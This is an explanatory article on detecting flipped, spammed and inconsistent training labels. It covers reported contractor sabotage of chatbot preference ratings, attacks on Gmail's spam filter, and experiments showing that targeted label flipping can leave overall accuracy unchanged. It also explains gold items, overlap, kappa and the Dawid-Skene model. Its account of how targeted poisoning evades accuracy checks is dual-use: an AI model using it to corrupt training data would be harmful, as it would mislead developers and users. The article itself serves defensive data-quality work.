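# Detecting flipped and inconsistent labels in training data

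## How labels go wrong and what the damage looks like

Supervised machine learning trains a model on examples paired with answers, called labels. A label might be "spam" on an email, "truck" on a photograph, or a mark beside the better of two chatbot replies. During training, the model changes until its outputs fit the labels, including the wrong ones. Detecting flipped and inconsistent labels means finding the wrong ones from the pattern of who gave which answer to which example, and when. Checking every label against the truth is rarely possible. As Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), a team that already had the true answer for each example would not need annotation.

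An annotator is any person, account or model that supplies a label. Large AI developers get much of their labelling done through brokers. bianet's *Humans in the machine* names Mercor, Surge and Outlier among the firms that recruit programmers, lawyers and journalists to write prompts and grade model outputs for companies such as OpenAI and Meta. One freelancer told bianet that the client on a project had sharply cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over, while the workforce tripled. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, by a writer who has done such work, repeats another rater's complaint about "vague or incomplete instructions, minimal training, and unrealistic time limits". Ordinary users also supply labels, such as when they press "report spam" on an email, mostly without thinking of it as work.

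### Five causes and the patterns they leave

An annotator who knows the task well will still sometimes press the wrong key. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) attributes this kind of random disagreement to temporary states such as inattention and fatigue. These slips can affect any class, in either direction, and a second annotator looking at the same item will seldom repeat them.

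An annotator who misunderstands the instructions makes the same mistake repeatedly. Someone who thinks pickups count as trucks, when the guidelines class them as cars, will mislabel nearly every pickup and get almost everything else right. If the guidelines are unclear, a whole team can misread them in the same way and agree on the wrong labels. Agreement is therefore evidence that a measurement is repeatable, but not that it is correct. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people with experience on annotation teams, give this kind of shared error as their main objection to treating agreement as proof of quality.

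Some items have no clear answer, so even careful annotators disagree about them. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 specialists in automated driving for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*. One said that different people may label the same vehicle a car, a truck or a van, and another recalled doubts about whether a pedestrian on a scooter should count as relevant. Counting such items as errors makes annotators look worse than they are, which is a good reason to count them separately, as *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) did in its audit of 400,000 documents. Harvey and colleagues also list impossible items, subjective questions and the annotator's own identity as sources of trouble distinct from plain error.

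A spammer answers without doing the task, usually to earn money faster. Spammers either pick answers at random or give the same answer every time, so their labels are unrelated to the items.

In label flipping, someone deliberately replaces correct labels with wrong ones and leaves the inputs unchanged. The flipping can be indiscriminate, affecting any class and making the model worse in general, or targeted, affecting only chosen classes or inputs. *GShield* (2025) describes a common form of the targeted attack, in which the attacker relabels every example of a source class as a target class, hoping that the model will confuse those two and stay accurate elsewhere. The paper concerns federated learning, where many participants train one shared model, each on its own data.

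The patterns are easier to compare with an invented example. Six annotators each label the same 1,000 photographs, 900 of cars and 100 of trucks. Sixty of the cars are pickups.

| Annotator | Cars called "truck" | Trucks called "car" | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, slips on 2% of items | 18 | 2 | 98% |
| Thinks pickups are trucks | 60 | 0 | 94% |
| Spammer, clicks at random | 450 | 50 | 50% |
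| Spammer, always answers "car" | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| Flips every label | 900 | 100 | 0% |
| Flips half of the trucks | 0 | 50 | 95% |

The score in the last column doesn't reliably show how each annotator is labeling. The spammer who always answers "car" scores 90% without looking at the pictures, and the targeted flipper scores higher than the honest annotator who misread the guidelines. The two middle columns are more useful. They come from the confusion matrix, which shows how often an annotator assigns each label to items of each true class. The annotator who flips everything must know the right answers to score so far below chance. That doesn't prove malice, because someone who thinks 1 is the best mark on a scale when it is the worst produces much the same confusion matrix as a saboteur. None of the columns identify ambiguous photographs, because finding those requires sorting by photograph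 instead of by annotator.

On rating scales, the size of an error can also indicate its cause. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* separates adjacent errors, where a label is one step from the true one, from distant errors. Adjacent errors typically reflect minor disagreements about the boundary between ratings, while distant errors often point to a serious misreading of the item or the scale.

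You cannot diagnose the cause of an error from a single label. The driving specialists attributed wrong class labels to ambiguous class boundaries, tired annotators and weak validation, and a van marked "truck" looks the same in all three cases. The cause matters because rewriting the guidelines will not stop a spammer, and dismissing an annotator will not clarify an ambiguous class boundary.

### Spam and sabotage in practice

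Cox (2026), in the 404 Media investigation *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors who rate and correct the outputs of OpenAI's models. Two of them said that people had been fired for using AI to do the work, and one of the three shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Some projects have more than ten thousand contractors, according to one of the internal documents Cox obtained. Two of the three contractors worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using AI to do the work and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

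Like a spammer, a contractor who pastes the task into a chatbot has not done the work, but the labels will not look random, and many may be right. Two annotators who use the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, so their labels are not independent, and their agreement makes both look reliable. The internal guidance that Cox obtained bars contractors who review others' work from using automated AI detectors, on the grounds that they are unreliable, and instructs them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". The clues include repeated words, heavy chatbot-style punctuation, and very fast completion.

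Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies. This person described either choosing at random without paying attention or purposely picking the worst output, at times to sabotage the training. In the vocabulary above, this annotator alternated between spam and label flipping. The labels were preference labels, which record which model response someone judged better. With two responses to choose from, a random pick is wrong about half the time and a deliberately bad one nearly always, so an even mix would give roughly 75% wrong labels. The contractor doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating, according to the fuller quotation in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. But other raters can correct a bad label only if they rate the same item and outvote it. If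 each item gets a single rating, the bad labels stay in the data and the other ratings only dilute them. The account comes from one anonymous source, and nobody has published a figure for how common such behaviour is.

An earlier case involved plain spam on a larger scale. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an Inc. magazine investigation into Scale AI, a data-labelling company in which Meta had just bought a 49% stake. Internal documents described a programme meant to supply Google with experts, which contributors filled with gibberish, incorrect information and GPT-generated text between March 2023 and April 2024. Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid and that some who were caught came back through a VPN, which hides where a connection comes from. A former queue manager recalled 800 spammers arriving in one team. Scale AI said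 the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents show "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". That reply strongly suggests that spam came in, but how much of it reached Google remains in dispute.

The clearest reports of deliberate label flipping on a working system involve users rather than paid staff. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports of what is and is not spam. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 in which groups of spammers tried to skew the filter by reporting huge numbers of their own emails as "not spam".

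### Why overall accuracy is a poor alarm

A team can sometimes discover wrong labels by waiting for the model to get worse. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, took 8,000 training images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Each collection has ten classes. They gave random wrong labels to a randomly chosen 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and measured accuracy on 2,000 correctly labelled test images.

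| Model | Images | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST | 90.05% | 87.65% | 85.90% | 83.00% |
| Linear support vector machine | MNIST | 84.00% | 81.25% | 80.45% | 79.05% |
| Random forest | MNIST | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.40% | 94.00% |
| Logistic regression | Fashion-MNIST | 82.95% | 81.05% | 79.75% | 77.95% |
| Linear support vector machine | Fashion-MNIST | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.05% | 70.65% |
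| Random forest | Fashion-MNIST | 84.55% | 83.85% | 83.95% | 84.35% |

Khan and Abusaqer conclude that label flipping visibly damages the standard metrics. This is true of the two linear models, which separate classes with straight boundaries. Logistic regression, for example, lost seven points on the digits. But the random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, lost only three quarters of a point on the digits and a fifth of a point on the clothing when 1,600 of its 8,000 training labels were wrong. Probably the random errors were spread too thinly over nine wrong classes for any of them to outvote the correct one. Differences that small are within the noise of a single run on 2,000 test images, so anyone watching only the forest's accuracy could have missed that a fifth of the labels were wrong.

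An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do much more damage than random flips would. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data could subvert a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) treated the choice of flips as an optimisation problem. On one artificial dataset of 100 examples, 20 random flips hardly changed the error rate, while 20 chosen ones raised it from 3.2% to 32.4%. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2014) extended these attacks, still assuming an attacker with perfect knowledge of the training data, and noted that an ordinary email account could be enough to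 tamper with the labels of a shared spam filter.

Those attackers wanted the largest possible error, but a targeted attacker wants only specific errors, and overall accuracy is nearly useless for detecting them. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles from Melbourne street recordings, using about 9,600 clips in six classes. Dahme then relabelled 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the clips) as cars without changing the audio. The model trained on these labels classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs. Overall accuracy was 87.6% both before and after the attack.

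The arithmetic behind this is short. Let each class *k* make up a share *b*ₖ of the test set, and let the model get a fraction *a*ₖ of that class right. Overall accuracy is the weighted sum

A = *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*a*ₙ.

Suppose an attack lowers accuracy on one class from *a* to *a*′ and doesn't change accuracy on the others. Overall accuracy then falls by *b*(*a* − *a*′), where *b* is the class's share of the examples. Since *a* is at most 1 and *a*′ is at least 0, the loss can't exceed *b*. Trucks are 2.7% of the clips, so a model that misclassifies every truck loses at most 2.7 points of overall accuracy. For a class that makes up one example in a thousand, the maximum loss is 0.1 points.

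Dahme presents the bound as holding for any model and any method of attack, but it holds only if the other classes keep their accuracy. If the flipped labels also make the model worse at recognizing buses, the total loss can exceed the bound. Even when the bound is low, some teams could still detect an attack. A team whose retrained models normally differ by a tenth of a point would notice a fall of two and a half points.

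Cars make up 84.4% of the clips in the experiment, so a program that always answered "car" would score only 3.2 points less than the clean model. The training set held about 182 trucks, so the 48 flips at the 0.5% rate removed roughly 26% of the class. The published percentages also fit a test set of only 39 trucks. Dahme measured no drop in accuracy, but a model that had recognised every truck and then misclassified 95.7% of them should have dropped about 2.6 points. Either the clean model already mistook many trucks for something other than cars, or gains on other clips made up the difference. Accuracy by class would show which happened, but Dahme does not report it for the clean model. Higher flipping rates did not increase the effect, although the row for 2% lists 192 flipped trucks, more than the training set contained.

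These oddities make the exact figures less reliable but don't affect the bound. A count of labels by class would have shown the training trucks falling from about 182 to 134, and a confusion matrix for the finished model would have shown nearly all the test trucks classified as cars. Dahme lists the confusion matrix among the controls that catch this attack. But it works only if the test labels are clean, and an attacker who can edit the training labels may be able to edit those too. It also works only at the level of whole classes. If someone flips the labels of just one model of truck, the errors are hidden in the results for the truck class, as the truck errors were hidden in the results for the whole dataset.

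### Measuring a check on the labels

The alternative is to examine the labels directly. Most methods for doing so give each label or annotator a suspicion score, where higher means more likely to be wrong. Flagging every label above some threshold gives a list for review, and precision and recall measure how good that list is. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that are flagged. If 960 of 9,600 labels are wrong, and a check flags 1,152 labels of which 720 are wrong, its precision is 720/1,152, or 62.5%, and its recall is 720/960, or 75%.

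Precision depends heavily on how many labels are wrong. The check in this example catches three in four wrong labels and falsely flags one in twenty correct ones. If it performed equally well on a set of 9,600 labels with only 48 wrong, the number in the truck attack, it would find 36 of them, so recall would still be 75%. But it would also flag about 478 of the 9,552 correct labels, so precision would fall to 7%, and a reviewer would have to check about 14 flagged labels for each real error.

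AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. It doesn't require a fixed threshold. If two wrong labels score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong label scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right label, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. AUROC doesn't reflect how rare wrong labels are. If the check from the previous paragraphs gave only two scores, "flagged" and "not flagged", its AUROC would be 0.85 on both datasets, although its precision is 62.5% on one and 7% on the other.

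All three measures require knowing which labels are wrong. Researchers usually ensure this by flipping some labels themselves in a dataset they trust. If they flip labels at random, a good result is weak evidence that the method works against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. A team with a live project has to estimate from a sample, either by having experts relabel it or by using gold items, which are items with trusted answers that the team mixes into an annotator's work unannounced.

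## What to record before labelling starts

Before labelling starts, a team has to decide what to store with each label and who will label which items. Both decisions take little effort at the start but are hard to reverse, because nobody can recover a vote that the software discarded, or find out who labelled a photograph if the file doesn't include the annotator's name.

| What to store with each label | What it makes possible later |
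|---|---|
| The answer as the annotator gave it, before any vote or correction | Comparing annotators and finding items on which they disagree |
| An annotator identifier that never changes and never passes to someone else | Adding up one annotator's errors across batches |
| The times when the item appeared and the answer arrived | Finding sudden changes and implausibly fast work |
| The version of the instructions in force | Telling a change of rules from a change of behaviour |
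| How the item reached the annotator, including any items skipped | Judging whether two annotators' error rates are comparable |

An annotator's identifier can be a pseudonym, as long as it stays the same from batch to batch. Suppose a broker delivers work in batches of 20 items and renumbers its staff each time. An annotator who gets 15% of 2,000 items wrong then appears in the records as 100 different people with about three errors each. Few of them stand out, because even an annotator with a true error rate of 5% makes three or more errors in about one batch in 13.

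The version of the instructions is also worth recording with each label. If the guidelines count pickups as cars in March and as trucks from April, every pickup labelled in March conflicts with every one labelled in April. A team that knows which version each label followed can convert the old labels or send them back, rather than mistaking the conflict for carelessness or for an annotator who suddenly started flipping labels.

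### What the majority label hides

Many projects collect several labels per item, keep the most common answer and delete the rest. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) points out that this majority vote treats all annotators as equally reliable and independent of one another. When one annotator is much worse than the others, the damage can be large, and the majority labels don't show which annotator caused it.

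Suppose three annotators each label the same 1,000 photographs as "car" or "truck". Two of them each mislabel 10% of the photographs, independently of each other, and the third flips every label. On average, the first two agree on the right answer 810 times, agree on the wrong one 10 times and disagree on the other 180. The third annotator votes for the wrong answer every time, so the majority label is wrong on 190 photographs. If the third annotator had the same 10% error rate as the others instead, it would be wrong on about 28.

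A team that kept the individual labels can repair this. The flipper contradicts the other two annotators on 810 of the 820 photographs where they agree, which is easy to notice. After deleting the flipper's votes, the team keeps those 820 labels and buys one more label for each of the 180 splits. If the new annotator is also wrong 10% of the time, 18 of those 180 labels will be wrong, which brings the total back to 28 errors. A team that kept only the majority label has 190 errors among 1,000 rows and can't tell which rows are wrong. Even if someone later reports the flipper, the team would have to relabel everything that person might have labelled.

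Storing only the majority label also makes a 3–2 vote look the same as a 5–0 vote, so the team can't tell ambiguous items from clear ones. The team can still compare the labels of similar inputs, or compare a label with a trained model's prediction, but these checks can identify only doubtful items, not the annotators who labelled them.

### A log that nobody can silently edit

Someone with write access to an ordinary database can change a label without leaving a trace. Dahme's truck attack amounted to changing 48 entries in a finished dataset. Records of the annotators' behaviour would not reveal such an edit, because the annotators did nothing wrong.

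A standard protection is an append-only log, in which a correction becomes a new entry and the old one stays. To make tampering visible, the software computes a hash for each entry, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the entry changes. Each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, *h*ᵢ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. Anyone who alters entry 500 in a log of 10,000 has to recompute 9,501 fingerprints to make the chain consistent again. A computer does that almost instantly, so the chain protects the log only if somebody regularly copies the latest fingerprint somewhere the database's administrators cannot change it.

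The US National Security Agency recommends much the same in *AI Data Security* (2025), written with two other US agencies and with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance calls for a signed, append-only ledger of data changes, so that no single party can manipulate the data undetected. It asks organisations to sign the original data cryptographically and anyone who revises the data to sign the revision. It explicitly includes data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains chatbots on preference labels.

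A signed log proves which account entered a label and that nobody has changed it since. It can't show that the label was correct when entered, so a dishonest annotator's labels pass all these tests.

### Who labels what

Randomly assigning items to annotators makes comparisons between annotators fair, although it doesn't detect bad labels by itself. If one annotator gets mostly night-time photographs and another mostly daytime ones, the first may have a higher error rate only because dark photographs are harder to label. With random assignment, both get about the same mix. In a pool with 10% trucks, an annotator who labels 200 random photographs should see about 20 trucks and will rarely see more than 30. An annotator who reports 60 either has a different idea of what a truck is or isn't looking at the photographs.

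Random assignment also limits targeted flipping. If 50 annotators share the work equally and each item goes to one of them, an annotator who wants to flip truck labels receives about 2% of the trucks. That annotator can collect far more if annotators choose their own tasks.

Platforms usually have priorities other than random assignment. According to *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), methods for assigning tasks generally balance workloads while taking account of each worker's skills, productivity and availability. Those are sensible goals, since some items, such as X-rays, need qualified annotators. The usual compromise is to randomise among the people qualified for an item, which is somewhat slower. Skipping can undo the benefit of randomising, because an attacker can skip everything except trucks, and honest annotators who skip hard items will look better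 than colleagues who attempt them. The table above therefore includes skipped items.

Overlap means giving the same item to several annotators. It reveals both ambiguous items and annotators who often disagree with their colleagues, and it needs no trusted answers. But it is expensive. Three labels for each of 10,000 items cost three times as much as one. If *N* items get *m* labels each from *M* annotators, assigned at random, two given annotators share on average

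*N* × *m*(*m* − 1) / (*M*(*M* − 1))

items. For 10,000 items, three labels and 50 annotators, that is about 24 shared items per pair. A cheaper plan gives three labels to a random tenth of the items and one label to the rest. It needs 12,000 labels instead of 30,000, but each pair then shares only two or three items. Each annotator still has about 60 items to compare with the answers of two colleagues, which is enough to find someone who clicks at random but too few for a detailed picture.

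How much overlap a team needs depends on what it wants to estimate. Some statistical models use the individual labels to estimate a full confusion matrix for every annotator. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, these models require at least on the order of *M* × *K*² labels, where *M* is the number of annotators and *K* is the number of classes. With 50 annotators and ten classes, that is about 5,000 labels, and reliable estimates for rare classes will take more.

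Overlap fails when annotators make the same mistakes, for example because they share a chatbot or a misreading of the guidelines.

A hidden repeat checks whether an annotator is consistent by showing them the same item twice, some time apart and without notice. It requires one extra label. If there are two classes and an annotator makes independent mistakes on a share *e* of items, the two answers will differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). This is 9.5% for an error rate of 5%, and 50% for random clicking. Repeats don't catch someone who always answers "car" or someone who flips every label, because their two answers always match. Repeats also fail if the annotator remembers the item, which is more likely with a striking photograph or a short gap.

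### Gold items and how they fail

Gold items let the team measure errors directly, because it already has a trusted answer for each one. Their costs differ from those of overlap, because experts must first agree on the answers and the team then pays annotators to label items that already have them. If one item in 20 is gold, about 5% of the labelling budget goes on testing.

The method works only if annotators can't tell which items are gold. They may recognise a gold item because it appears repeatedly, looks cleaner than the rest, or because someone has shared the answers. An annotator who recognises gold items can label those carefully and be careless or dishonest with everything else.

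Gold items can be too easy. Experts agree fastest on clear cases, so a team in a hurry tends to fill its gold set with them. The team can use clear photographs to identify someone who clicks at random, but it can't identify an annotator who thinks pickups are trucks if the set contains no pickups. The trusted answers can also be wrong. If 3% of them are, an annotator who makes no mistakes appears to have an error rate of 3%, and error rates are overstated most for the best annotators.

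### How many gold items it takes

Suppose a normal annotator gets 5% of gold items wrong and the team wants to catch anyone who gets 15% wrong. It accepts a 1% chance of flagging a normal annotator (the false-alarm rate) and wants a 90% chance of flagging a bad one (the power). The usual approximation for the number of gold items per annotator is

*n* = [ ( *z*₁ √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) ) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ]²

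Here *p*₀ is the normal error rate and *p*₁ is the rate to catch. The values *z*₁ = 2.326 and *z*₂ = 1.282 are the numbers of standard deviations above the mean beyond which 1% and 10% of the bell curve lie. With *p*₀ = 0.05 and *p*₁ = 0.15, the two terms in the numerator are 2.326 × 0.218 = 0.507 and 1.282 × 0.357 = 0.458. Dividing their sum, 0.965, by the gap of 0.10 between the two rates gives 9.65, and squaring that gives about 93 gold items.

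The gap enters as a square, so the number rises steeply as the gap narrows.

| Error rate to catch, when 5% is normal | Gold items per annotator |
|---|---|
| 25% | 28 |
| 15% | 93 |
| 10% | 318 |
| 8% | 812 |
| 7% | 1,739 |

If one item in 20 is gold, an annotator has to label about 1,860 items before the team has 93 gold results. Many annotators will have left by then. The approximation also slightly underestimates the number of gold items needed, because errors come in whole numbers. With 93 items, flagging anyone who makes 10 or more errors gives a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, while raising the threshold to 11 lowers the power to 84%. An exact calculation shows that meeting both targets requires 108 gold items and a threshold of 12 errors. Even then, a team with 1,000 normal annotators should expect to flag up to 10 of them by chance.

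If annotators can recognise gold items, you need many more of them to detect a high error rate. For example, if an annotator with a 15% error rate recognises half of the gold items and gets those right, the measured error rate is 7.5%. Distinguishing 7.5% from 5% takes about 1,140 gold items, instead of the 93 needed to distinguish 15% from 5%.

The six invented annotators from the previous section show which kinds of bad labelling the two tests can find. In the table, the gold items and the repeats are both random samples of the same photographs, 90% of which show cars and 10% trucks.

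| Annotator | Repeats answered differently | Expected errors on 93 gold items |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, slips on 2% of items | 4% | 2 |
| Thinks pickups are trucks | 0% | 6 |
| Spammer, clicks at random | 50% | 47 |
| Spammer, always answers "car" | 0% | 9 |
| Flips every label | 0% | 93 |
| Flips half of the trucks, choosing afresh each time | 5% | 5 |

Flagging annotators at 10 errors always catches the random clicker and the total flipper, but slightly more than half the time it misses the spammer who always answers "car". The targeted flipper makes no more errors than a normal annotator, so a larger random sample of gold items would not help catch them.

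Choosing gold items by class makes it easier to catch an annotator who flips labels in only one class. If the team flags anyone who mislabels at least three of nine gold trucks, it has a 91% chance of catching someone who flips half of the trucks and a 0.8% chance of flagging an honest annotator. A random draw would need about 90 gold items to include nine trucks. However, the team has to guess which class an attacker will choose or pay for enough gold items in every class. If trucks are much more common in the gold set than in ordinary work, an alert annotator may also notice that trucks are usually tests.

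### When an account is not one person

All of these measurements assume that one identifier stands for one person, but it stands for an account, and people trade accounts. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters posed as buyers, sellers and account owners in Facebook and WhatsApp groups. Most of the trade they found was in accounts for Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary. Outlier pays annotators according to the country they live in, so a verified account from a rich country is valuable to someone in a poorer one.

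Some people buy such an account outright. Others, known as taskers, do the work for an owner who passed the identity check, and the two split the pay. One tasker in Kenya said a Canadian owner gave him half. Taskers hide their location with residential proxies, which route a connection through a home internet address in the account's country. Another Kenyan contact said he managed a team of taskers and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

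Nobody knows how common this trade is. The figures come from sellers, one of whom took $100 from the reporters for an account and never delivered it. But several taskers supplied screenshots or other details of accounts they had used, and the complaint about the 40 blocked accounts suggests that the trade is real and that Outlier catches some of it. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it also uses behavioural signals and fraud detection. It did not directly answer when asked whether it could be certain that the person who signed up was the one doing the work.

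People who share an account may still label well. The tasker with the Canadian account said that poor work got accounts suspended, so he had a reason to do the job well. But sharing makes labels harder to check, because the account's record mixes several people's work. If the owner labels 1,000 items with a 5% error rate and a tasker then labels 1,000 with a 25% error rate, the account's average is 15%, which matches neither person's error rate. An owner can also pass the entry test and hand over the account the next day. Hidden repeats may expose the change, since two people will resolve ambiguous items differently, but only if some items are labelled before the handover and repeated after it. Storing a session identifier and device details with each label also helps, because a team can then calculate an error rate for each session or device.

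Account trading also lets one person hold several accounts, so the labels those accounts give the same item are not independent. Someone whose account a platform has closed can also return under another account with a clean record.

### What official guidance and law ask for

In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes label flipping as a simple strategy that needs no knowledge of the model. It says standard performance metrics can usually reveal indiscriminate poisoning, although Khan and Abusaqer's random forest barely lost accuracy with a fifth of its labels wrong. It calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". To reduce the risk, it suggests access controls, data cleaning and validation, and ways of attesting where a dataset came from and that nobody has altered it. NIST is also preparing more detailed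 security controls, including a volume for AI developers. NIST (2026) plans to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow.

The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026, developers must have suitable practices for managing their training, validation and test data, covering its origin, annotation, labelling and cleaning. The datasets must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". The article sets no maximum error rate and doesn't mention overlap or gold items, so developers have to decide what is suitable and be able to defend the choice. According to the Commission's text of Annex IV, the technical documentation must also describe the data's provenance, the labelling procedures and the cleaning methods where relevant.

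Poisoning comes under a separate provision. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must include, where appropriate, measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attempts to manipulate training data. This rule would seem to cover an annotator who flips labels on purpose, while Article 10 covers one who misreads the guidelines, and the same records have to serve for both cases.

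Neither article applies yet, as of early December 2026. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally does not have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly.

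## Comparing annotators with one another

A team that gives the same items to several annotators can compare the annotators with one another, even without gold items. This works only if most annotators are right more often than wrong and make their mistakes independently.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It is misleading when one class is much more common than the others. Suppose annotators mark 1,000 chatbot replies as "safe" or "unsafe", and 900 of the replies are safe. Someone who answers "safe" every time without reading will agree with a perfect annotator on 90% of the replies.

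Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both annotators kept their usual mix of labels but assigned them at random. The perfect annotator answers "safe" 90% of the time and the other 100%, so by chance they would agree on 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 of the replies. Kappa is therefore (0.9 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and a negative kappa means the annotators agree less often than expected by chance.

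Kappa falls as one class becomes rarer, even if the annotators are just as careful. Two annotators who each mislabel 2% of items, independently, agree on 96% of them whatever the mix of classes. Their kappa is 0.92 if half of the replies are unsafe, but 0.32 if only 1% are. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement when one class is rare, and so penalises annotators too heavily. The low value still reflects a real problem, because in the second case only about a third of each annotator's "unsafe" labels would be correct. But a team can't sensibly apply the same kappa threshold to datasets with different mixes of classes.

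A team can score each annotator by averaging their kappas with each colleague, but a low average doesn't show who is wrong. If two annotators wrongly label pickups as trucks and a third labels everything correctly, the third has the lowest average. The average also gives agreement with a spammer as much weight as agreement with a careful annotator.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene's 1979 model gets around this by estimating the true labels and each annotator's reliability together, so that reliable annotators count for more. Its unknowns are the share of items in each class, written π*ₖ* for class *k*, and a confusion matrix for each annotator, in which *C*ₘ(*ℓ* | *k*) is the probability that annotator *m* gives the label *ℓ* to an item whose true class is *k*. The model assumes that the annotators' answers are independent of one another once the true class is fixed.

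If the team knew these numbers, Bayes' rule would give the probability that item *i* belongs to class *k*:

*q*ᵢ(*k*) ∝ π*ₖ* × *C*₁(*ℓ*₁ | *k*) × *C*₂(*ℓ*₂ | *k*) × … × *C*_M(*ℓ*_M | *k*)

where *ℓ*₁ to *ℓ*_M are the answers that the item received. The symbol ∝ means that the products for the different classes still need dividing by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

Suppose safe and unsafe chatbot replies are equally common. For both kinds, annotators A and B are right 80% of the time and annotator C is right 30% of the time. A labels one reply "unsafe", while B and C label it "safe".

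- If the reply is unsafe, A is right and B and C are wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.112.
- If the reply is safe, A is wrong and B and C are right, which has probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.048.

The probability of "unsafe" is 0.112/(0.112 + 0.048) = 0.70, against the majority vote. A and B are equally reliable and cancel each other out, so the result depends on C, who is usually wrong. It also depends on the class shares. If only 10% of replies were unsafe, the same three answers would give a probability of 0.21.

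In practice the team knows neither the true labels nor the confusion matrices. It can estimate each from the other with a loop called expectation maximisation:

1. For each item, set the starting probability of each class to its share of the votes. An item with two votes for "car" and one for "truck" starts at two thirds car.
2. Estimate every annotator's confusion matrix, counting that item as two thirds of a car and one third of a truck. To find *C*ₘ(*ℓ* | *k*), add up *q*ᵢ(*k*) over the items that annotator *m* labelled *ℓ*, and divide by the sum of *q*ᵢ(*k*) over all the items that *m* labelled.
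3. Estimate each class share π*ₖ* as the average of *q*ᵢ(*k*) over all items.
4. Use Bayes' rule to recalculate the class probabilities of every item.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers barely change.

The three annotators from the previous section illustrate the loop. A and B each mislabelled 10% of the 1,000 photographs and C flipped every label, so the majority vote was wrong on 190. For simplicity, we assume that half the photographs show cars and give each annotator a single accuracy instead of a confusion matrix.

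| Round | Estimated accuracy of A and B | Estimated accuracy of C | Probability that A is right when B and C both disagree with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

At first C looks only somewhat worse than the others, because C's votes helped decide the starting labels. But C's estimated accuracy of 0.40 is already low enough for the model to choose the opposite of C's answer on the 180 photographs where A and B disagree, which makes all 180 labels correct. Ten errors remain, on photographs where all three annotators gave the same wrong answer. After six rounds the model reverses those too, but only because C flips every label, so an answer that C supports is almost certainly wrong.

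### What the model can get wrong

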